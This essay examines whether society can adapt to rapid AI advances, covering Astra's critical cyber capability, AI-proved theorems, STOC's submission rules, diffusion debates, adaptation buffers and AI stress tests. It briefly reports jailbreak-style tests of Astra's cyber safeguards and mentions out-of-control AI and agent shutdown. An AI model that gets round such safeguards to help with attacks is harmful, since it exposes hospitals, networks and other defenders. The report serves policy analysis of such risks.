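On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it was developing. The term comes from a safety framework that OpenAI first published in December 2023. A model counts as critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

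OpenAI published this warning the day after reaching its conclusion, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also said that the safeguards were now good enough for a release, with the strongest cyber abilities limited at first to selected testers. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the requests Astra did not refuse, about one in twelve.

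OpenAI responded quickly, partly because it had a framework in place before any model came close to the threshold. But the company set the threshold, ran the tests and judged its own safeguards, although it also planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

Restricted access soon became a more regular arrangement. On 6 October Anthropic announced that Project Glasswing's members would move into a broader programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

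### Proofs that hardly anyone understood

On the same day, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, it is very hard to compute an answer even slightly better than a standard method's approximation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. A computer had checked that proof and some of the others, but people had apparently understood almost none of them.

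According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, soon after proving the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. VP ≠ VNP concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are very similar, and the determinant takes fairly few additions and multiplications to calculate. The conjecture is that the permanent takes vastly more as the grid grows. Since the late 1970s, theorists had regarded it as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem.

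Mathematicians want to know why a statement is true, partly so that they can use the ideas elsewhere. Their lag in adapting to AI is therefore mostly the gap between what AI has proved and what people understand. In an update to *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical effects from the October results. He expected some once people understood the ideas, unless they were happy to leave that work to AI too. While this lag delays practical uses, the results have little effect outside mathematics.

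### Too many papers

Conferences had begun to react before October. In theoretical computer science, conferences select and publish much of the best work, and the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading one. Its 2027 organisers wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. They worried about a flood of submissions, more mediocre papers, and speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results.

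Their new rules were public by 23 September. STOC's call for papers limits each author to five submissions. Authors must give their names, post the paper publicly and supply a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but authors must disclose any substantive use.

STOC's two previous editions each received about 800 papers. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list shows 1,665, about twice the earlier number and above the forecast, despite a new limit of five papers per person. The limit restrains only people who would have submitted six or more, so it doesn't prevent growth from more people submitting one or two each.

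That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 committee members, compared with about 8 at the old volume. Watching every video would take at least 555 hours, so reviewers don't have to. But STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, and the committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. The rules therefore shift some of the checking from reviewers to authors.

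*The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, Computational Complexity, warns that the limit could hurt students whose advisers write many papers, and that videos could count against people who aren't native English speakers. Naming authors also reverses STOC's 2023 move to anonymous submissions. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, doubts that disclosure serves any purpose if reviewers aren't supposed to use it.

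Conferences have kept working so far. Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS), another conference in the field, received 66% more submissions than the year before and still finished its reviews and published its list of accepted papers. STOC's committee calls its rules experiments, and it is too early to say whether they select better papers, because STOC will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027.

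The organisers of FOCS, the field's other leading conference, haven't settled their rules. After a lively meeting on 9 November, in *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio asked members about similar limits and videos, and about how to cope with "several generations of substantial improvements within the cycle of one conference". Answers are due by 4 January 2027. At STOC, where the cycle lasts seven months from deadline to meeting, a paper reporting partial progress on VP ≠ VNP would have been out of date three weeks after the deadline.

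### Judging people

Universities have long used published papers to decide whom to hire, but a long list of papers is now weaker evidence about a candidate. A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number from before then. The group also wants committees to test more thoroughly how well candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard. The proposal is not binding. It would also let established researchers submit a long list of older papers, while people just starting out could submit only three.

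*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) recommends the guidelines but describes several problems they leave unsolved. If committees use AI disclosures to judge candidates, candidates will word them carefully, and perhaps misleadingly. Recommendation letters are less informative now that AI seems to write many of them. Committees may also end up rewarding candidates for having access to expensive models. A company could postpone hiring until it understood how AI would affect the job, but university departments tend to fill a post while they have it because it may be gone next year.

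Young theorists face these problems in a difficult job market. Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) predicts that the strongest candidates will find good positions but others will have more trouble than before. It attributes the trouble to university finances and visa policy as well as AI, so the job market is poor evidence of how much harm AI has done.

### How hard were these tests?

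Optimists can fairly say that institutions in both fields changed their rules within months and that neither field stopped working. Software companies still issued patches, and conferences still selected papers. Some responses came much faster than New York's 2023 reversal of its school ban on ChatGPT. People in both fields also used AI to keep up with AI. These two fields stand out because AI capability jumped so quickly, not because of how things turned out, but two are far too few to give a failure rate.

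But computer security stayed calm partly because Anthropic, the company that was ahead, chose not to release Mythos Preview without strong safeguards in April. If it had, flaws awaiting repair would have piled up while anyone could use the model to search for them. In May Anthropic expected many companies to develop equally capable models soon, and OpenAI expects open-source models to reach that level too. People can run open-source models on their own machines, where the developer can't redirect a dangerous request or shut the model down. The experience of 2026 is therefore a better guide to advances that the leading developer can hold back than to those that several groups reach at once.

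Academic publishing is also an easier test than a hospital or a power grid, which nobody could safely run by trial and error. If STOC accepts a bad paper or rejects a good one, the authors may suffer, but the committee can try a different rule next year.

Both fields were also unusually well placed to adapt, because security engineers and theoretical computer scientists know a lot about computers, and a committee of 99 can change its rules by a vote. Even so, open-source maintainers had to ask for fewer reports, and STOC received more papers than it had forecast. Courts, licensing bodies and school systems usually have less technical expertise and take much longer to change their rules.

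## Can society adapt faster as AI speeds up?

If change comes ten times as fast and society still takes as long to respond, it falls ten times as far behind. But AI advances may take a long time to affect most people, and society may also learn to respond faster. People may learn from staged releases, prepare before a dangerous capability becomes common, and use AI to do some of the adapting. These are better grounds for optimism than the calm after ChatGPT's release, because each is a way society could cope.

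### Slow diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use, as distinct from its invention. The best-known case for expecting AI to diffuse slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates three kinds of progress that people often treat as one. Researchers develop methods, such as large language models, that make AI more capable. Companies use those methods to build applications, such as a code editor that suggests the next line. People and organisations then adopt the applications, which can mean learning new skills, redesigning jobs or changing the law. These steps happen at different speeds, so a sudden improvement in methods may take many years to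 affect most workplaces. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little at first. They gained much more once they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes have serious consequences. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models are harder to test for every situation in which they might be used. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand their road tests only as far as safety allowed.

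If this is right, a jump in capability that takes months will reach hospitals, courts and schools over many years. Society could then cope without adapting any faster than it has before.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that the most aggressive users of a technology set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked mainly at the most cautious. A hospital buys a sepsis tool after long meetings and pays experts to install it, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also doubts that the history of self-driving cars shows a lasting limit on how fast AI can spread. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a future AI that learned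 as efficiently wouldn't need two decades of road tests.

The AI Futures Project is most concerned with adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories face few obstacles to using their own models for AI research, so AI capabilities could keep accelerating while ordinary firms are still deciding which AI products to buy.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly answered this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), writing that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its effects depend on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot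 for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023.

The gap between 76% and 12% probably comes mostly from what the surveys counted, since a doctor can use ChatGPT for clinical work without asking it to check a diagnosis. Figures for the whole population also depend on what is counted. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, puts the share of work hours spent using it at only 0.5% to 3.5%. Both sides can therefore cite an accurate statistic. The share of hours is the better guide to how much work has changed, but even a few minutes can matter a great deal if, as the AI Futures Project suggests, a government official spends them asking a chatbot how to set tariffs. All these figures predate the AI agents of 2026, which may spread differently.

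The evidence on jobs so far mostly favours Narayanan and Kapoor. By their account, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI's effects on the labour market so far look like those of an ordinary general-purpose technology. But he was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that slow diffusion gives little protection against misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. The danger depends on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can withstand the attacks that succeed. They noted that defenders have already absorbed one superhuman technology, the automated tools that have long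 found software flaws at a scale no person could match. But they recalled a period when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites, and said they did not expect the transition to AI to be "smooth by default". They consider schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies poorly defended.

The other weak point is AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even self-improving AI would run into limits outside the laboratory, such as regulation and the need to test products on real people. Yet in a footnote to their 2025 guide, they wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI systems began improving themselves.

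By November 2026 they took that possibility seriously enough to help found a research organisation that will try to measure progress towards it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report an early test in which expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by AI agents. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on such open-ended work and on tasks whose success is easy to verify. The year's mathematical proofs are consistent with this, because a computer can check a proof. But AI research also includes a lot of checkable work, such as making a program run faster, so automation could speed up the research considerably before AI can do all of it.

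Kapoor and colleagues still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of adoption, but they say that institutions "need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose". Slow diffusion gives institutions time to make those reforms, but it also makes the reforms easy to postpone. If capability keeps growing while most people use little of it, several years of change could arrive at once when a price falls, a regulator approves a product, or one large firm adopts AI and its competitors feel they must follow.

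### Releasing AI in steps

OpenAI's case for releasing systems gradually is that society, in its words from November 2025, "finds ways to co-evolve with the technology". People meet a weak version of a problem while mistakes still do little harm, see what goes wrong, and change their habits and rules before a stronger version arrives. Developers learn from the failures as well.

Warnings alone may not work. For example, Altman told a16z that when OpenAI talked about AGI before ChatGPT, people replied that it wasn't happening or that they didn't care, and then "all of a sudden they really cared".

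Attention is only the first step, though. People who have merely got used to a danger may look as calm as people who have learned to handle it, so we have to tell them apart by how they perform.

Fraud that uses a copy of a relative's voice could show whether people are learning to resist a threat or only getting used to it. If they are learning, a smaller share of attempts should succeed, banks should stop the payments sooner, and people should do better against related tricks they haven't met, such as faked video calls. If they are only getting used to it, they will say they worry less while just as many lose money. Researchers would need to test people with both old and new fakes, because someone can get better at spotting fakes and still fall behind as the fakes improve. Counting reported losses wouldn't be enough, since losses also depend on how many attempts criminals make.

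Experience with ordinary phishing suggests that exposure alone teaches people little. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-month randomised experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. The employees received ten rounds of simulated phishing emails, and those who fell for one could get training on the spot. On average, the failure rate of trained employees was less than two percentage points lower than that of untrained employees. Most people spent very little time on the training material.

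Institutions may learn better than individuals because they can write down procedures and make everyone follow them. The clearest sign of such learning would be a faster response to each new problem of similar difficulty. For example, if New York's schools learned from their ChatGPT ban, they should need less than four and a half months to settle their rules for AI agents that can complete a whole online course. Nobody seems to have collected such response times across many school systems or regulators, so the claim that society co-evolves with AI is plausible but largely untested.

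Releases also have to be far enough apart. Suppose an institution has a response time of six months and every release brings the same small amount of change. If releases come every six months, the institution is never more than about 1.6 releases behind. If they come every two months, it ends up about 3.5 releases behind.

Earlier technologies often arrived gradually without anyone planning it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that computers were expensive in the 1990s and the internet was slow and had few sites, so people learned to use it while it improved. A new AI capability reaches everyone at once, and people have to decide straight away whether to use it. A developer can give them more time by holding capabilities back, but the public will then be practising on weaker systems than the developer has. Altman told a16z that OpenAI gets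 "to see a year or two in advance" what its models will be able to do, and that lead means a larger gap in capability when AI advances faster.

### Time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes deliberately using the delay between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability to prepare for misuse. During this "adaptation buffer", as she calls it, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do.

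The buffer exists because training the best model in the world costs more every year, while matching any fixed level of performance soon costs much less. Dangerous abilities depend on reaching a fixed level, so a model that can help a novice attack a power grid will still be able to do so when better models exist, and more and more people will be able to afford one like it. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the authorities had to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land. Permanent restriction would become steadily more intrusive and less effective, so she would use a temporary lead to strengthen defences. Her examples include teaching infrastructure operators about coming threats, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

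*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) sorts measures against harmful uses of AI into three kinds. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, defence stops that use from causing harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For an attack that locks a hospital's records, avoidance might mean prosecuting the gangs that carry out such attacks, defence might mean patching the software, and remedy might mean keeping backups and a way to treat patients on paper. People assess a risk, choose measures and put them in place, then repeat the cycle as AI changes. The paper defines resilience as the capacity to adapt, which here means being able to keep repeating this cycle.

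Remedies can help even when nobody foresaw the exact attack. Paper records are useful whether a criminal, an AI agent or a flood has shut down the computers. This matters because forecasts will miss some AI capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities "in ways you were not considering in advance". But remedies are little use against irreversible harm.

How much society can prepare depends on how long the buffer lasts. One way to estimate its length is to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, lag behind the best proprietary ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since proprietary models first reached the same score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights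 and gradient updates of 2025* considered models small enough to run on a home computer.

| Open-weight models compared | Lag behind the frontier |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Open models, by length of task (Mozilla) | About 4.4 months |
| Best models for a consumer graphics chip (Epoch AI) | A year or less |

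The lag between closed and open models may also be shrinking. Mozilla found that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The trends may well not continue, but they give no reason to expect a longer lag.

A model's general score can differ from its skill at a particular attack, so the buffer for one danger could be longer or shorter than these figures. Toner's buffer can also begin before a release if tests show that a capability is coming. Even so, three or four months is short for most institutions. It is little more than the 90 days that software maintainers get to fix a single flaw.

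Cost can add to the delay. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an attack that took $100,000 worth of computing when it first became possible would take $1,000 worth about 22 months later. But the rate varies widely. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent. A 13-fold annual fall would give only about 47-fold over 18 months.

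Other estimates vary just as much. In 2025, OpenAI suggested a 40-fold yearly fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found a 3.23-fold yearly fall on a mathematics test, and another that found yearly falls of up to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. The cost of the $100,000 attack would drop to $1,000 in nearly four years at the slowest of these rates, or in eight months at the fastest.

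These are the costs of using a model, but attackers also need a capable one that won't refuse their requests. The buffer therefore lasts until they can both obtain such a model and afford to run it. If an attack is cheap from the start, the buffer lasts only until open-weight models catch up. It may last a year or two for an expensive attack, except against governments and rich criminal groups.

American officials were dealing with a buffer of this kind in December 2026. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Three agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", while the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto,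 2026) adds that a deadline in the transition fell on 1 January, and that the episode had made the ability to switch algorithms quickly the real measure of readiness.

The early disclosure is what Toner recommends, and it gave defenders extra time. But they had replacement encryption to switch to only because of earlier work on a different danger, quantum computers. In 2016, the US standards agency began looking for encryption that could withstand them, and it published its first finished standards in 2024. More than two years later, operators were still switching. A buffer of a few months would have been far too short if that work had started only with the AI discoveries.

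Toner acknowledges that the strategy may fail. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She also limits her argument to people misusing AI, and is much less confident that adaptation would protect anyone from smarter-than-human AI systems that are out of control.

Faster AI progress could make the buffer shorter or longer. If every developer sped up tenfold, a 93-day lag would shrink to about nine days. But if only the leading laboratories had AI that could do most of their research, their rivals might take longer to match them, and the buffer would grow. Defenders would then depend on those laboratories to share what they knew.

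### AI as a helper

AI can speed up some of the work of adapting. *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment with 453 professionals in which ChatGPT cut the time needed for tasks such as writing a press release or a short report by 40% and improved the quality. Drafting a new exam policy or a safety notice is similar work. AI can also help repair software, as it did with Firefox, and search records for signs of trouble faster than any team of people. Newer models have already overtaken the ones used in these examples, so the possible savings are probably larger now.

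Other steps take time that AI can't easily remove. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its government partners settled the design of their vaccine two days later. American regulators authorised it on 18 December, 342 days after the genome was published. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of that time. Testing took much of the rest, partly because regulators wanted at least half of the participants to have been followed for two months after their last dose.

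Elections, court appeals and professional training also have fixed periods. An American doctor spends four years in medical school and at least three more in supervised hospital work. An AI tutor might speed up the lectures, but a trainee still has to see how patients fare over months. Trust also takes time, because people want to see a record of good performance build up. Kapoor and colleagues point to continuing resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

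Some of these delays are avoidable. During the pandemic, companies overlapped the stages of their trials and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Kapoor and colleagues want people to investigate such bottlenecks and ask, for example, whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing. Other delays protect people, and removing them would make an institution worse at its job. A two-month wait can reveal side effects, and an appeal can free someone whom a court wrongly convicted.

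The fixed steps put a ceiling on how much AI can help. Let f be the share of the response time that AI can't shorten, and suppose AI makes the rest s times as fast. The new response time, as a share of the old one, is:

f + (1 − f)/s

Dividing 1 by this gives the overall speed-up:

| Share of time AI can't shorten | Rest becomes ten times as fast | Rest becomes instant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
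| 20% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law. If change comes ten times as fast, an institution can keep its lag the same only if fixed steps take up no more than a tenth of its present response time. If they take up the full tenth, the remaining work would have to become instant. Fixed steps can take up a larger share if the institution can tolerate a larger lag. In the earlier example, a two-year response time had to fall to about seven and a half months for society to absorb a decade of change in one year. If AI made the flexible work ten times as fast, the institution could meet that target with fixed steps taking up just under a quarter of the original two years.

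For response times to fall this far, institutions would have to adopt AI quickly themselves. This is a problem for anyone who relies on both slow diffusion and AI assistance. If hospitals and courts take decades to adopt AI, they will also be slow to get its help, while attackers and AI laboratories may be using the latest models within days. In the optimists' best case, AI spreads quickly to defenders and regulators but slowly everywhere else. That would not happen automatically, but it could happen if governments pay for it and grant early access, as Project Glasswing did for some software makers.

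People would also need to trust AI's work without checking all of it, or the checking would limit the pace, as it partly did for open-source maintainers. And the amount of work would have to stay about the same. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that in competitive fields such as law and science, faster work often just escalates the competition. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft ten times as many documents, the judge has more to read, and the case may take as long as before.

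Finally, the improvement would have to continue for as long as AI kept accelerating. If AI progress sped up tenfold, an institution that now takes two years to respond would have to do so in about ten weeks to lag no further behind than it does now. After a second tenfold speed-up, it would have about a week. Self-updating software could meet that deadline, but an election or a clinical trial could not, so institutions that depend on them would have to start preparing earlier or slow the change that reaches them.

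## How could adaptive capacity be measured before it is needed?

The shocks society has already absorbed show that its breaking point is higher than those shocks, but not how much higher. Pushing society to that point to find out would be unsafe, so researchers can instead examine the institutions that would have to respond to a sudden advance in AI, calculate how they would fare in a specified emergency, and watch for signs that they are already struggling. These methods are less developed for AI than for banks or hurricanes.

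### Taking stock of a country

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposed a way to assess how ready a country is for a particular AI risk. They sort the evidence under three concepts. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a country more susceptible to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the people and systems that respond in the immediate aftermath of a shock. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists. (This is a narrower meaning than the largest or fastest change a society can adjust to, which would depend on all three.)

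Nobody can observe these capacities directly. Assessors therefore choose a risk, work out how it could cause harm, and pick measurable indicators that stand in for each capacity. Gandhi and colleagues tried this for Australia with public data. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, their indicators included:

| Concept | Australian evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | 97.1% internet penetration; cyberattacks on 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees, against an average of 19.5% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries |
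| Coping capacity | A national centre that responds to incidents around the clock; 1.8 million developers on the coding site GitHub, as a proxy for security professionals |
| Adaptive capacity | Top tier of a global cybersecurity index; 70% of businesses report taking preventive measures; 15% of government entities met required security practices in 2024 |

The last row is the most useful because its entries conflict. Anyone who looked only at the index would conclude that Australia was a model for other countries and miss that most of its government entities fell short of the country's own requirements. The GitHub figure is also weak evidence, because most developers aren't security specialists and the count doesn't show how many could drop their work to help in an emergency.

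Gandhi and colleagues didn't give Australia an overall score. They had no definition of adequate resilience and no comparable scores for other countries, so they could suggest improvements but couldn't say whether Australia would withstand a serious attack. For biological risks, they relied heavily on the Global Health Security Index, an earlier edition of which had ranked the United States first shortly before Covid-19. They also left out loss of control over AI, because researchers haven't yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it.

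The framework describes a country at one point in time, which is a serious limitation if the main worry is speed. It can show that a country is short of security staff, but not how long it would take to train more.

### What companies contribute

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) uses the framework to assess how a company's decisions about AI agents make society more or less able to cope when those agents fail. It defines 16 indicators, based mainly on expert recommendations for managing the risks of agents. One vulnerability indicator is how much an agent may do without human approval, and one indicator of coping capacity is whether somebody can halt it. The indicators of adaptive capacity include testing by outsiders and public reporting of incidents.

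They tried the method on Microsoft by searching 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords, reading the matches and keeping 142 passages. Coverage was strongest where resilience helps sell products, such as security software and tools that give each agent a verifiable identity, and weakest where a promise could cost the company money, such as an obligation to shut agents down or compensate people the agents harm.

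Counting matching passages alone would have been misleading. Risk thresholds had the most matches of any indicator, 25, yet Microsoft did not rule out deploying a model that reached the critical level, promising "further review and mitigations" instead. Error remediation had 15 matches, but "remediation" usually meant repairing software.

Microsoft may do more or less in practice than its public documents disclose. No one has yet shown that companies with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents. Simons and colleagues suggest checking this against incident databases. That would be the most valuable next step, because without it a high score might mean only that a company writes thorough documents.

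### Do resilience measures work?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes four things that resilience measures can do. In a cyberattack, stronger logins help an organisation resist, and isolating infected machines helps it absorb the damage while essential services continue. Offline backups help it recover, and reporting the incident helps others adapt.

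Current efforts have been judged "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage, and there is little concrete evidence that most measures work when AI is involved. The measures may still help, but a plan that works for one attack a year might fail if ten came in a month.

Resilience is also a public good, so each organisation has an incentive to let others pay for it. Bengio and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes that money will support.

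### The bank tests of 2009

Bank regulators use a more demanding method, the stress test, which estimates how a bank would fare in an emergency that hasn't happened. In February 2009, five months after Lehman Brothers failed, American regulators began testing the country's 19 largest banks.

The regulators first specified a recession worse than most forecasters expected. In it, unemployment would reach 10.4% by the end of 2010, and house prices would fall by more than a quarter in two years. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by Congress's audit office, explains that the regulators started with the consensus forecast and made it more severe based on how accurate such forecasts had been in the past. They then used their own judgement to decide how severe the test should be.

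Next they calculated each bank's losses. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) put the total at about $600 billion over two years. To pass, a bank had to end 2010 with common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, above 4% of its risk-weighted assets. It also had to meet a 6% target for a broader measure of capital. Ten banks fell short, by a combined $185 billion. Asset sales, other changes to their capital and better revenues than the scenario assumed had already cut the shortfall to $75 billion when the results came out in May.

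The ten banks then had a month to submit a plan and until 9 November to raise the money. Nine raised it privately, and the Treasury provided $3.8 billion to the tenth, GMAC. The Federal Reserve (2009) reported that common equity at the ten had risen by more than $77 billion.

Before the test, all 19 banks had exceeded the legal minimum for capital, many by a wide margin. This usual measure of strength therefore hadn't shown that more than half would fall short in a deeper recession. The banks' own stress tests hadn't helped much either, since regulators and bank officials told GAO that they did not cover the banks' holdings comprehensively.

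Many observers thought the regulators' scenario was too mild. They were partly right about unemployment, which reached 10.0% at the end of 2009, slightly above the scenario's 9.7%. But house prices had fallen only about 2% by then, compared with 21% in the scenario. A bank that passed the test could survive one particular recession, on the regulators' assumptions, but another kind of shock might still have brought it down.

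### What an AI test could specify

An AI stress test would need the same parts: a scenario, a pass mark and somebody with the power to require a remedy. Suppose that a model that finds software flaws as well as the best restricted one is released for free download, and that a hospital group then receives 100 urgent software fixes a week for ten weeks. (These numbers are illustrative.) If the group can test and install 40 a week, 600 will be waiting at the end, and the last to arrive will wait 15 weeks. If the pass mark is a maximum wait of four weeks, the group needs to handle 72 a week, 32 more than it can. A regulator could give it six months to hire staff or replace its oldest systems.

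The hard part is justifying the figure of 100. The 2009 regulators could compare their estimates with American loan losses going back to 1921, and they had a record of how often economic forecasters were wrong. AI forecasters have a much shorter record, which includes some very large errors, such as their 2021 predictions of how well models would do at competition mathematics. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly plateau by 2030 or accelerate dramatically. A scenario drawn from that range could be anything from trivial to impossible to pass.

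Even a correct forecast of capability wouldn't be enough. The 2009 regulators could translate a recession into expected loss rates for mortgages, credit cards and other loans, but there is no similar table for translating a model's test scores into attacks per week. Attackers can also study what defenders have practised and try something else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise acknowledges that preparing for unknown incidents is difficult.

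Testers can avoid part of this problem by specifying the disruption and leaving its cause open. For example, a hospital can test whether it could treat patients for a week without computers. Testers can also run what bank supervisors call a reverse stress test, increasing the number of weekly fixes until the hospital can no longer cope. This estimates the hospital's threshold directly, but testers would still have to judge how likely AI is to push the hospital that far.

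### The Bank of England's attempt

The Bank of England has begun to test the financial system for risks from AI. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another regulator, to run AI-specific stress tests (BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*). A member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had told the lawmakers that an AI stress test of markets would be valuable (Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026)). In April the Bank denied that it was waiting to see what happened and said it was already using simulations and scenario analysis (Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026)).

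Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, described the work in a July letter to the committee. The Financial Policy Committee had used three scenarios to explore how quickly firms might repair flaws, how AI might improve, and how soon attackers might get the strongest models. The danger differed, but in every scenario AI could greatly increase the number of flaws firms had to deal with. Bailey warned that this could threaten the whole system even if nobody attacked, because firms that patch in a hurry make mistakes and cause outages.

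According to the letter, the Bank was considering two possible remedies: critical firms should be able to rebuild their systems from blank machines, or they should keep a stand-in facility that could provide a minimum service.

In October the Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). By late November it had decided to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of operational resilience, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It was also preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate during several cyber incidents at once.

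The Bank has scenarios and some candidate remedies, but it will not have a measured shortfall from this test until 2027 at the earliest. Finance is one of the easier places to start because regulators can order a bank to fix the problems a test reveals, whereas nobody can order the volunteers who maintain open-source software to do the same.

### Signs of strain

Between tests, an institution's ordinary work provides evidence of its limits. A growing backlog, like the pile of submissions at STOC, suggests that work is arriving faster than people can do it. But a backlog can also grow because people have become better at finding problems that were already there, as happened when Anthropic scanned open-source software. And it can shrink because people stop reporting problems or staff stop checking their work properly. How long urgent cases have been waiting is usually more informative than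 how many there are.

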